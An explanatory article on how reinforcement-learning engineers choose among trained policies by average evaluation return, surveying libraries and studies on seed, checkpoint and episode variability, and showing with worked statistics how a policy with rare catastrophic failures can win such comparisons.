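# Choosing Reinforcement-Learning Policies by Average Evaluation Return, and the Rare Catastrophes It Can Miss

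## What is being chosen, and by what rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used this method to build programs that beat people at chess and to teach legged robots to walk.

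Training usually produces dozens or hundreds of versions of an agent, and somebody has to choose which one to keep. The most common method is to run each version a few times, average its scores and keep the version with the highest average. This works well for many purposes, but it can select a version that on rare occasions does something disastrous, because a few runs may not include the disaster.

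A simulated two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground. Many times a second, the program reads the robot's joint angles, speed and tilt, and sets the force at each motor. The *policy* is the trained rule that turns each reading into an action. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for every state, so the robot may act differently each time it is in the same state. An *episode* is one run, from a starting position until the robot falls, reaches the far side or runs out of time. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way. If the reward at each step is the distance gained minus a small penalty for motor effort, a clean crossing might have a return of about 300, and an early fall a return close to zero.

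Many algorithms also apply a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) treats a discount that is not part of the task as part of the algorithm, and recommends measuring performance without it. "Return" here means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

### How one project yields a thousand policies

An engineer who trains the walking robot twice with identical code will probably get two robots that walk differently. The policy is a neural network whose initial weights are random, and the terrain and the actions the robot tries also depend on chance. A single number, the *random seed*, determines all of these random choices, so changing the seed gives a different training run and a different policy. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat, and each trained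 agent to an individual rat in a maze, with its own starting constitution and history of experience.

Policies also vary with the *hyperparameters*, the numbers the engineer sets before training, such as how large a correction the algorithm makes after each batch of experience. Nobody knows the good values in advance, so engineers try several.

The choice also includes which point in training to take the policy from, because the last policy of a run is often not its best. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a page of advice from a widely used open-source library, warns of huge drops in performance in the middle of training. Part of the cause is that the policy generates the data it learns from, which mostly doesn't happen in other kinds of machine learning. An update that makes the robot stumble also fills the next batch of data with stumbling. Engineers therefore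 save *checkpoints*, copies of the policy at intervals, in case the robot walks better with an earlier copy than with the last one.

Five hyperparameter settings, with ten seeds for each and twenty checkpoints per run, give 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 policies. All of them are *candidates* for the one place on the real robot or in the published table. Each is a different rule for moving the legs, but they are not independent attempts, because the twenty checkpoints from one run are closely related.

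A thousand is a realistic number of candidates. *Hyperparameter Tuning*, the guide for Stable-Baselines3's companion package RL Baselines3 Zoo, lists a default budget of 500 trials, each with its own settings. The evaluation tool described in Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* tests the current policy every 10,000 steps by default, so a million-step run in a single environment tests 100 candidates from one seed.

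### The score

Let an engineer run policy $\pi$ for $n$ episodes and write down the returns $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The *mean evaluation return* is

$$\bar{R}_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i .$$

Five crossings that return 290, 305, 310, 298 and 297 give a mean evaluation return of 300.

The engineer wants to know the *true mean*, $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, which is the average return over infinitely many episodes with all the starting positions and chance variations in terrain that the environment can produce. Engineers can compute it exactly only in small environments with known dynamics, so elsewhere they use the sample average as an estimate. For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions, though the average of any one sample of five episodes can be well above or below the true mean. Echevarrieta and colleagues needed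 a reliable reference for their experiments, so they ran every policy from 500 starting states, a hundred times as many as the five episodes their own selection rule used.

### Three ways of picking the winner

Echevarrieta and colleagues examined several open-source libraries and found three rules for choosing a policy, mostly unstated. The researchers say experimenters tend to treat the library as a black box, choosing an environment, an algorithm and a seed and accepting whatever policy it returns.

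The simplest rule is to keep the last policy. Stable-Baselines3 does this by default because its designers wanted users to be able to resume training from the current state. Its checkpoint tool saves policies at regular intervals but does not rank them. The tuning component of Ray, a framework for large computing jobs, keeps every checkpoint on disk by default. If the user caps the number, it keeps the most recent ones unless the user also names a score to rank them by. This rule does not use an average to choose a checkpoint, although users may still compare averages afterwards to choose between seeds or hyperparameter settings.

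A second rule keeps the policy with the best average on training data. The robot completes episodes throughout training, so the program can average the returns from the most recent ones, say the last 50, and save a copy of the policy whenever that average reaches a new high. This needs no extra simulation. Echevarrieta and colleagues name two libraries that do it, Sample Factory and RL Games. The RL Games project page, *High-performance Reinforcement Learning framework for games and robotics*, lists a setting for how long to wait before saving the checkpoint with the best score, and a separate evaluation feature that is off by default. The settings file for one Sample Factory run on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, uses reward as the measure of "best" and averages statistics over 100 episodes, but it sets the program to load the latest checkpoint, not the best one.

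The running average does not measure a single policy, because the algorithm keeps updating the policy while the 50 episodes accumulate. The training robot also makes deliberately random moves to explore, which a deployed robot would not normally do. The Stable-Baselines3 advice is that training curves underestimate the agent, presumably because of these moves. Echevarrieta and colleagues warn that the score can instead be too high, because it comes from the same data that shaped the policy and because older episodes keep the average up for a while after a sudden collapse. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger probably depends on the task.

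The remaining rule uses separate validation episodes. At intervals the program runs the current policy, without learning, in a copy of the environment, computes the mean evaluation return and saves the policy if that mean is the highest so far. Stable-Baselines3 offers this as an option, with a default of five episodes per test, and writes the best policy to disk only if the user names a folder. By default the policy takes its preferred action each time instead of drawing one at random. The advice page suggests between 5 and 20 episodes "to have a good estimate", and Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, a function for testing a policy on demand, has used 10 by default. The source code of RLlib, the reinforcement-learning library within Ray, also sets a default of 10, but separate evaluation is off unless the user turns it on. When it is off, the user sees training figures smoothed over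 100 episodes.

In RLlib, one word in a metric's name can determine whether a checkpoint is chosen on training data or validation data. In *Cannot retreive checkpoint from tune due to nested metrics of RLlib*, a thread on Ray's user forum, Morphlng had finished a training run and wanted the checkpoint with the highest mean return over training episodes, but the software could not find the metric. A reply proposed a longer name beginning with "evaluation", which refers to the mean over separate episodes. The thread was about retrieving the file, and nobody discussed which average was the better basis for choosing a checkpoint.

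Each test uses few episodes because validation takes simulator time away from learning. Echevarrieta and colleagues tried a grid of configurations and settled on five episodes per test, with tests spaced so that validation used about a fifth as much simulator time as learning. Of the three rules, this one came closest to the best policy of each run in their experiments.

Luck can affect which policy the usual implementation selects, for two reasons. First, Stable-Baselines3 draws new starting positions for every test, so one checkpoint may get easier starts than the next. Echevarrieta and colleagues avoided this by giving every checkpoint the same starts. Second, the program stores only the highest average return so far and the policy that achieved it, and never retests that policy. A policy that had five easy starts can therefore stay selected for the rest of the run, even if a later one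 is better.

*Selection episodes* are the episodes used to compare candidates and pick the winner, however those episodes come about. *Test episodes* are new episodes that played no part in the choice, and none of the three rules requires them.

### Comparing, choosing, reporting

People compute mean evaluation returns for at least three purposes, and a mean that suits one purpose can suit another poorly.

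A researcher who compares two algorithms is evaluating training procedures, so the relevant unit is the training run, and the evidence is a set of runs with different seeds, including failures. Patterson and colleagues propose a workflow with at least 15 runs of each algorithm at its chosen hyperparameters. They urge caution about dropping outliers, because a seed that produced a very poor policy is evidence about the algorithm. The comparison can be sound whether or not any particular policy performs well.

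Choosing a policy to deploy is nearly the reverse. The engineer can discard the robots that perform badly, since none of them will ever leave the simulator, but needs to know how one fixed set of network weights will behave over every episode it will ever run. An excellent average across ten seeds is weak assurance about the one seed whose policy is deployed. Running more selection episodes on that policy would help the engineer a good deal but do little for the researcher, who needs more seeds.

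The right number to report depends on the claim. Patterson and colleagues distinguish scientific studies, which try to establish how an algorithm behaves, from demonstrations, which show that an engineered system can do something. The best of a thousand walking robots is a fair demonstration, but its score doesn't describe what the algorithm usually produces. The score that won the selection is also an unreliable estimate of the winner's own true mean, because good luck in the selection episodes helps a candidate win. Estimating that mean fairly requires separate test episodes.

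The case that matters most here is deployment, and there the choice of yardstick has consequences. Echevarrieta and colleagues judge each selection rule by how close the chosen policy comes to the best one in the run, and "best" means highest mean return over the 500 reference episodes. By that standard small samples do respectably. Across seven simulated control tasks, the ranking of policies from five episodes had an average correlation with the 500-episode ranking of between 0.84 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. (The sequences run from untrained to fully trained policies, so a good part of that order is easy to get right. Telling apart the leading few is harder.)

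Suppose one candidate moves faster than any other but, about once in a thousand episodes, locks a knee at full speed and wrecks the robot. A *catastrophe* is a rare event like this, whose harm outweighs the gains of many ordinary episodes. The chance that it never occurs in five selection episodes is over 99%, and even in 500 episodes it is about 60%. If it doesn't occur, this candidate may top the engineer's table of a thousand averages, and nothing in the table will distinguish it from a safe one. How much can anyone learn from an average over a few episodes about events too rare to appear in them?

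## How much do policies from the same algorithm differ?

How much we can learn from average returns depends on why they differ. The returns in the engineer's table of a thousand walking robots vary for three reasons. Robots trained from different seeds walk differently (*seed spread*), as do copies saved at different moments of one training run (*checkpoint spread*). A single fixed robot also gets a different return on each crossing because the terrain and starting position change (*episode spread*).

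If the three act roughly independently, the variance of a mean evaluation return over $n$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{R}_n) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{n}.$$

More selection episodes shrink only the last term. With enough of them, the differences left in the table are differences in true mean, which the engineer wants to select on. The extra episodes don't make the robot any steadier, so its crossings after deployment still vary by the full episode spread.

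Researchers can easily use the wrong measure of spread when comparing methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models with reinforcement learning, gives an example in which the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.05. With that much variation, a researcher needs 16 seeds per method to establish a gain of 5 percentage points, and about 99 for a gain of 2. The calculation is invalid if the 0.05 measures variation between checkpoints of one run or within one evaluation.

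### Between seeds

The best-known demonstration of how much results vary with the random seed is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The runs had the same hyperparameters and differed only in their seeds. The researchers split them into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

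There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and this result comes from just one of them. The p-value therefore shows what an unlucky split can produce, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

Results still vary widely between seeds in recent work. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks that run fast enough for many repetitions, to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the average over seeds was about ±90% of that average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

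These intervals describe the average over seeds, so they narrow as the researchers add runs, even though the individual policies differ as much as before. An interval of ±30% from ten seeds implies a standard deviation between single seeds of 40 to 50% of the mean, and ±5% implies 7 or 8%. These figures combine return with a separate count of unsafe events, so they don't describe return alone. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the three runs happened to score similarly, so similar scores from three runs are weak evidence that further runs will match them.

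How much policies from the same algorithm differ depends heavily on the task. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) lists returns for three individual seeds per combination of task and algorithm. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, three agents trained with PPO, a popular successor to TRPO, had returns of 3,444, 3,557 and 3,575. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, three baseline agents trained with DQN, another common algorithm, had returns ranging from −31.6, which was a crash, to 180.

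Some of the measured spread between seeds is noise from the evaluation episodes. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the two on a grid-world task by evaluating the same final weights several times. Noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without, so most of the variance came from real differences between the trained policies. A pass-or-fail verdict was much less stable than the average. Replaying the saved checkpoints with new validation episodes changed the verdict on whether a run had learned the task for 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

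Training scores can be a poor guide to how seeds differ in evaluation. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), seeds with similar training records had evaluation success rates from about 26% to 67%. Late-training success would have ranked two seeds in the wrong order, since one fell from 68% late in training to 53% in evaluation while the other rose from 31% to 59%.

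The seed doesn't always determine the policy either. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained PPO to allocate an investment portfolio, with 100 seeds. Repeated runs of a single seed on the same device had validation scores from −5.1% to +33.5%, a spread 72% as wide as the range across all 100 seeds. The runs differed because the graphics processor did its arithmetic in different orders. The order slightly changes how numbers are rounded, and these differences can compound over 1,200 training episodes. Fixing the order makes a run repeatable but slower. Training was repeatable in *Memory or a Clock?*, where six runs retrained from the same seeds ended with bit-for-bit identical weights. An engineer who plans to deploy a policy should therefore save its weights rather than rely on retraining it from the same seed.

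Seeds and evaluation episodes account for more of the variation in performance among good candidates than among candidates in general. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divided the variance in performance between task, hyperparameter configuration, seed and evaluation episode. When only the best quarter of each method's configurations was included, the configuration share fell and the seed and episode shares rose. This is expected, but it also describes the last stage of selection, when the engineer has already discarded the bad hyperparameters.

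Agents trained from different seeds can also have nearly the same average return and behave differently. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game with many separate skills to learn. Agents from three seeds had mean returns of 45.4, 47.5 and 45.3. They beat a warrior on a lower floor, one of the game's skills, in 0%, 24.6% and 1.8% of their episodes. The agent with the highest return was also the best at this skill, but a two-point gap in return doesn't show that one agent could do something the others almost never did.

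### Between checkpoints of one run

Echevarrieta and colleagues, whose comparison of selection rules came up earlier, also measured how far a policy falls back during training. They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of their seven tasks, and scored the policies along the way by the 500-episode reference average. Their measure, the *degradation* at a given moment of a run, is

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{B - C}{B - \min(C, M)},$$

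where $C$ is the current policy's score, $B$ is the best score so far and $M$ is the average score of all policies so far. If the best robot so far has a score of 300, the average is 200 and the current robot has 260, the degradation is 40/100 = 0.4. A value of 0 means that the current policy is the best yet, and 1 means that it has fallen to the run's average or below.

| Task | Median degradation |
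|---|---|
| LunarLander (continuous controls) | 0.02 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.10 |
| Swimmer | 0.12 |
| Hopper | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.32 |
| Walker2d | 0.44 |

The last policy in a run is typically almost as good as the best one on LunarLander, but on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, its lead over the run's average is typically only slightly more than half of the best policy's lead.

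The researchers then compared the last policy with the one chosen on validation episodes. Leaving out ties, validation chose the better policy in 66% of cases with degradation below 0.25, 95% of cases between 0.25 and 0.75, and 100% of cases above 0.75. The 100% figure is partly due to the definition of degradation, since high degradation means that the last policy is poor and almost any sensible rule will beat it. Compared with the rule that selects on training data, validation chose the better policy in 75%, 88% and 92% of cases in the same three ranges, and these results are harder to attribute to the definition.

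"Better" still means a higher average over the 500 reference episodes. A robot that falls badly once in 200 crossings can have the same score as a slightly slower one that never falls, and the study doesn't measure the lower tail of each policy's returns. It provides good evidence that validation finds policies with high averages, but no evidence about whether those policies are safe.

How much a seed's return varies between checkpoints also depends on the algorithm. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds. Over a typical seed's last 20 checkpoints, the standard deviation of returns was 5.1 to 21.0 points for two variants of DQN and at most 0.6 for the paper's proposed method. The DQN seeds looked more different from one another when each was scored by its final checkpoint alone, because variation between checkpoints was then counted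 as variation between seeds.

### One update away

Checkpoints are usually thousands of updates apart. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues examined how a single update can change a policy's return in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023). They collected 600 policies from three algorithms, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative next updates, each from a different batch of data, and ran each resulting policy once for 1,000 time steps. The simulator was deterministic, the policies took no random actions and every run began from the same state, so all the variation in return came from the update.

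Policies with the same average return after an update often had very different distributions around it. Some were narrow, and others had a long tail of very low returns. To measure the tail, the researchers used the probability that the return $Y$ after one update falls below half its most common value:

$$\mathrm{LTP}(Y) = P\left[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\right].$$

For many policies, some updates would have cut the return by at least half. In the worst cases, about one update in ten would have done so.

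To see how those failures happened, the researchers took policies with a tail and compared, step by step, a successful run and a failing run from the same starting policy. In nearly every pair, the two runs collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. On Walker2d, the agent fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so there the agent got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward, and only sometimes recovered.

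Two Hopper policies had similar average returns but behaved differently. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its returns had a thick lower tail. The other had an upright gait that was sometimes slower but very stable.

These tails describe variation across neighbouring policies, whereas a deployed policy is frozen and gets no further updates. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a long tail may also cope worse with unexpected disturbances in deployment. That seems plausible, since a small change in the robot's actions could cause the same misstep whether it comes from an update or a worn joint, but their experiments don't establish it. The finding is still a problem for selection, because an engineer using a validation test will usually reject a neighbour that has already collapsed but can easily accept a policy on the edge of collapse, which still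 walks well.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated this kind of measurement for PPO with ten seeds per task. The standard deviation of returns after an update was 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d. They also changed the training to penalise heavy-tailed predictions of return, which cut the Walker2d figure to 196 at comparable returns but raised the HalfCheetah figure to 413. Some of this fragility evidently comes from the training method, though the change doesn't help on every task.

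### Between episodes of one policy

A policy's score still varies between episodes after the engineer has chosen and frozen the policy. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari video games with three algorithms and ten seeds each, then ran every agent for 100 episodes. In one set of agents, all ten seeds had similar distributions of scores. Anyone who sampled a few episodes from each agent would have seen differences and attributed them to the seeds, when they came from variation between episodes.

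The scores of the PPO agents on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, around a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. The small standard error means the researchers knew the mean precisely, but it is little help in predicting the score of the next game. On Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with an algorithm called A2C formed two clusters. Their mean of 2,425 fell in the gap between the clusters, so the agents rarely scored near it.

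*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) introduced the term *policy reproducibility* for a policy's ability to get similar returns over many episodes. Its example is a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while policy B makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. The two have the same expected return, but most people would probably prefer B. Reproducibility matters for selection only because the spread of returns varies from policy to policy. If every policy's returns were spread around their mean in the same way, the policy with the highest mean would be the best choice even for a cautious user.

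To measure reproducibility they used the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a return from the middle one:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\left(\,|R_i - \mathrm{median}(R)|\,\right).$$

Each policy was run 256 times, with ten seeds per algorithm. On Ant with noise in the actions, SAC, a widely used algorithm, had a MAD of 119 and an average return of about 6,750. Evolution strategies, which train by randomly perturbing a policy's weights and moving towards the changes that score well, had a MAD below 1 and a return of about 4,350. This apparent trade-off between return and steadiness was not clear on HalfCheetah, where TD3, another standard algorithm, had both a lower MAD and a higher return than evolution strategies under the same kind of noise.

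A low MAD shows that a policy's ordinary episodes have similar returns, but it reveals very little about the worst ones. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 100 and a burned one 0. Policy A's median return is then 100, and 85% of its mornings match that median, so its MAD is 0, the best possible value, even though it burns the eggs about once a week. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues offer as an alternative, is also 0, while the standard deviation is about 36. They chose the MAD because a few outliers can distort other measures when the number of episodes is small. That is sensible if the outliers are accidents of measurement, but the MAD also hides rare catastrophes, which are outliers too.

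Some policies have bad episodes that are both frequent and severe. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes one fixed HalfCheetah policy whose episodes formed separate low-cost and high-cost clusters, with 85 of 200 exceeding ten times the budget for unsafe events. A handful of selection episodes would very likely include one of those 85, but would probably miss the knee that locks once in a thousand crossings.

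### What selection can find in the spread

Selection is worthwhile because policies from the same algorithm differ. Where returns vary between seeds by 40% of the mean, an engineer who trains ten policies and keeps the best will usually do much better than one who trains only one. On Walker2d, going back to an earlier checkpoint can recover much of the performance lost in the last updates.

The same search also covers more kinds of behaviour, including risky ones. A thousand candidates are more likely than a single run to include something like the fast, unstable gait that Rahn and colleagues found on Hopper. If the gait's speed raises the return and its falls are rare, the engineer's rule will tend to select it.

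Average return and the rate of catastrophic episodes can both rise even when an agent's weights stay the same. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) took a trained Craftax agent and, without changing its weights, had it periodically try several short sequences of moves and commit to the most promising one. Returns shifted upwards, and the share of episodes below the original average fell from 34.5% to 27.5%. But the standard deviation rose from 8.1 to 9.5, and the share of episodes with what the paper calls catastrophic returns roughly doubled, from 3.0% to 6.1%. An engineer who compared only the averages would therefore have chosen the version with more catastrophic episodes. This was not a matched experiment, however, because the two sets of episodes came from different mixes of runs.

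## How can a policy with a rare catastrophe get the best average?

Suppose the engineer has narrowed the thousand walking robots down to two. Policy A is careful, and its returns have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Policy B walks faster. Its ordinary episodes have a mean return of 105, also with a standard deviation of 10, but in one episode in a thousand the robot's knee locks and the return is −10,000. The engineer knows none of this, so she runs each policy for the same number of episodes and keeps the one with the higher average.

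B's true mean is

$$0.999 \times 105 + 0.001 \times (-10{,}000) = 104.895 - 10 = 94.895,$$

about five points below A's. A is therefore the better choice even for someone who cares only about the long-run average and has no special dislike of risk. Yet if the engineer runs 40 episodes of each, B wins about 95% of the time.

### Why more episodes help the risky policy at first

B can win in two ways. The more common is that no catastrophe happens during the test, which has probability $0.999^n$ over $n$ episodes. B's expected return is then 5 points higher, but ordinary noise in the two averages can still reverse their order. Each average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2/n}$. If ordinary returns are normally distributed, B then leads with probability $\Phi(0.354\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard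 normal variable falls below $z$, and 0.354 is 5 divided by $10\sqrt{2}$.

B can also win despite a catastrophe, but only in a long test. One catastrophe lowers B's average by $10{,}105/n$ points, which is more than its 5-point lead unless $n$ is above about 2,000. For shorter tests, then,

$$P(\text{B wins}) \approx 0.999^n \times \Phi(0.354\sqrt{n}).$$

| Episodes of each policy | Chance that B has no catastrophe | Chance that B leads if it has none | Chance that B wins |
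|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 79% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 87% | 86% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95% |
| 100 | 90.5% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | almost 100% | 20% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | almost 100% | 4% |

Going from 5 to 40 episodes per policy makes the engineer more likely to choose B, the worse policy. The extra episodes average out most of the ordinary noise, which was the main reason A might have scored higher, but they are still far too few to make a catastrophe likely. The chance that she picks B peaks at around 40 episodes, and A doesn't become the more likely choice until each policy has run for about 700.

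The same reasoning gives a rough condition for trouble in general. Let $g$ be the risky policy's advantage in ordinary episodes, $\sigma$ the ordinary standard deviation and $p$ the probability of a catastrophe. The risky policy is very likely to win when

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{g^2} \ll n \ll \frac{1}{p},$$

that is, when the test is long enough to reveal the advantage and too short to reveal the catastrophe. In this example the two limits are 8 and 1,000, and most of the test lengths that people use in practice lie between them. If B's advantage were 1 point instead of 5, the limits would be 200 and 1,000, and B would never win more than about 69% of comparisons at any test length. So the problem is worst when the risky policy is clearly better in ordinary episodes.

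A standard sample-size calculation doesn't help. An engineer who expects a gap of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10 needs about 63 episodes per policy for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but at 63 episodes B wins 94% of the time. A short pilot run has the same weakness, because B's ordinary episodes vary exactly as much as A's. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to direct test runs towards the situations that matter most for the worst outcomes. It acknowledges that a short pilot can miss a rare but consequential outcome, which can lead the method to assign too few further tests to it.

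In the 3,000-episode row, B still wins one comparison in five, even though a test of that length includes at least one catastrophe 95% of the time. With exactly one catastrophe, B's average is 105 − 3.4 = 101.6, which beats A's 100. An engineer who looked through the individual returns would see a −10,000 and probably reject B, but one who compared only the averages would keep it. B's chance of winning also rises from about 22% at 1,500 episodes to 29% at 2,500, because by then its average stays above A's after one catastrophe. It falls again as a second catastrophe becomes likely.

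All of these numbers grow as catastrophes get rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that a tester who samples episodes at random needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ of them to be confident that a policy fails less often than some rate $\varepsilon$. Their example is a company that decides one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, and the company would have to drive at least that far to find out.

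### An average that is usually too high

The sample average is an unbiased estimate of B's true mean too, but its errors cancel out only over many evaluations, and an engineer normally runs only one.

With 100 episodes, B has no catastrophe in about nine evaluations out of ten, and its average is then close to 105, about 10 points above its true mean. In the other evaluations, the average is too low by an average of 96 points, since a single catastrophe brings it down to about 4. The estimate is unbiased because the many small overestimates and the few large underestimates cancel out in expectation. With ten episodes, 99% of evaluations overestimate B's true mean, and with 1,000 about 55% do.

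Statisticians describe a distribution like B's as *negatively skewed*, meaning that it has a long tail on the low side. The usual measure is

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma_R^3},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of all returns, catastrophes included. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives extra weight to the large ones. A's skewness is 0, while B's is about −31.5, because the −10,000 outweighs everything else. Averages of many episodes are less skewed than single returns, but the improvement is slow: the skewness of a 100-episode average of B's returns is still about −3.

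Error bars make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because their width comes from the same sample that missed the catastrophe. B's true standard deviation is about 320, nearly all of it from the catastrophe. In a 100-episode test without one, the engineer measures a standard deviation of about 10 and computes a 95% confidence interval of roughly 103 to 107, well above the true mean of 94.9. Only tests that happen to include a catastrophe give intervals wide enough to contain the true mean, so the nominal 95% interval is correct about 10% of the time.

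The same pattern is familiar in finance. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that a short record is more misleading for investments exposed to sudden losses than for those exposed to sudden gains, and that this is why banks seem very profitable outside a crisis. Instead of relying on the observed mean, the book recommends estimating the shape of the underlying distribution and deriving its "shadow" mean from that. This can work when extreme outcomes continue the pattern of ordinary ones, as with floods. It wouldn't work for B, because its ordinary returns contain no trace of the locking knee. The engineer couldn't tell from a curve fitted to a hundred returns around 105 that −10,000 was possible.

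People who learn from small samples make the same mistake. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The other half had to discover them by clicking on two buttons, each of which produced a random outcome. They could click as often as they liked before choosing, and typically did so about 15 times in all. One problem had the same structure as the choice between A and B. Students could take a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 16 out of 25 took the certain loss, compared with only 7 out of 25 of those who sampled.

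Some of that difference may come from human habits that don't affect a computed average, such as giving more weight to recent outcomes. But part of it follows from the arithmetic of small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source where an event has a 10% chance, about 392 of them will see it fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more. Across the experiment's six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied.

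### When risk pays, when it doesn't, and when the return leaves it out

B won because it earned a higher return than A in ordinary episodes. Suppose instead that B is no faster than A, so that its ordinary mean is 100 and its true mean is about 89.9. The two policies are then equally likely to come out ahead in tests without a catastrophe. B is never more likely to win than A overall, and its chances fall as the test gets longer. It wins about 50% of comparisons with 10 episodes each, 45% with 100, 18% with 1,000 and 2% with 3,000.

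The engineer would still deploy B in nearly half of her 100-episode comparisons, which is bad, but her rule doesn't favor B, since a coin toss would choose it slightly more often. When taking the risk raises the return in ordinary episodes, a coin toss would be much safer than the 100-episode comparison, because it would choose B 50% of the time instead of 90%. This difference also matters when she chooses among many candidates instead of two.

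More episodes can help only if the return includes the harm. Suppose the locked knee injures a bystander, but the simulator has no bystanders, so the episode ends with an ordinary return of about 105. B's true mean return is then 105, and it is the better policy by the only measure the engineer has. B wins 87% of comparisons with 10 episodes per policy and more than 99.9% with 100, so running more episodes would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong choice. This is one reason why *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* and other studies in safe reinforcement learning count unsafe events separately from reward.

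In practice, a reward function often includes a penalty for the harm, but one so small that the harm is effectively missing from the return. The engineer's simulator might treat a wrecked robot as a failed crossing with a return of 0. B's true mean would then be 104.9, and B would be the right choice by that measure. A has the higher true mean only if a catastrophe brings the return below about −4,900, equivalent to losing the return from about fifty ordinary crossings. Few designers would choose a penalty that large for a fall, partly because huge penalties can make training difficult.

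Software can also shrink the penalty before the engineer sees it. Programmers often add a layer of code, called a wrapper, between the environment and the agent, for example to rescale rewards or limit them to a fixed range. If a wrapper limits each reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of −10,000 becomes −1. According to the documentation for Stable-Baselines3's evaluation function, wrappers that change rewards or cut episodes short also change the evaluation results, unless the user adds a monitor that records the original values.

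*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) shows that a higher mean return can come with more catastrophes. In the paper, agents learn to defend a computer network, and an episode counts as catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds a threshold that represents a coordinated attack on several machines. Three versions trained only to maximise return had catastrophes in 1%, 1.5% and 3.5% of episodes. A version with limits on its operating costs had a lower mean return but no catastrophic episodes.

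The researchers also report the conditional value at risk, or *CVaR*, here the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. It was −9,694 for the version without catastrophes and between −5,864 and −6,226 for the other three, so an engineer who looked only at the worst returns would also have rejected the catastrophe-free version. The catastrophe rates come from small samples (1% was a single episode out of 100), so the order of the three unconstrained versions means little, but the gap in CVaR is large.

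### Where the higher ordinary return comes from

A risky policy can have higher returns in ordinary episodes, often because safety margins lower the return in every episode but help only in the few where something goes wrong. A robot can save time by taking longer strides, lifting its feet less or leaving less room to brake, and it is rewarded for this on every crossing. Risky policies don't always have higher ordinary returns, however, as Flageat and colleagues' HalfCheetah results showed.

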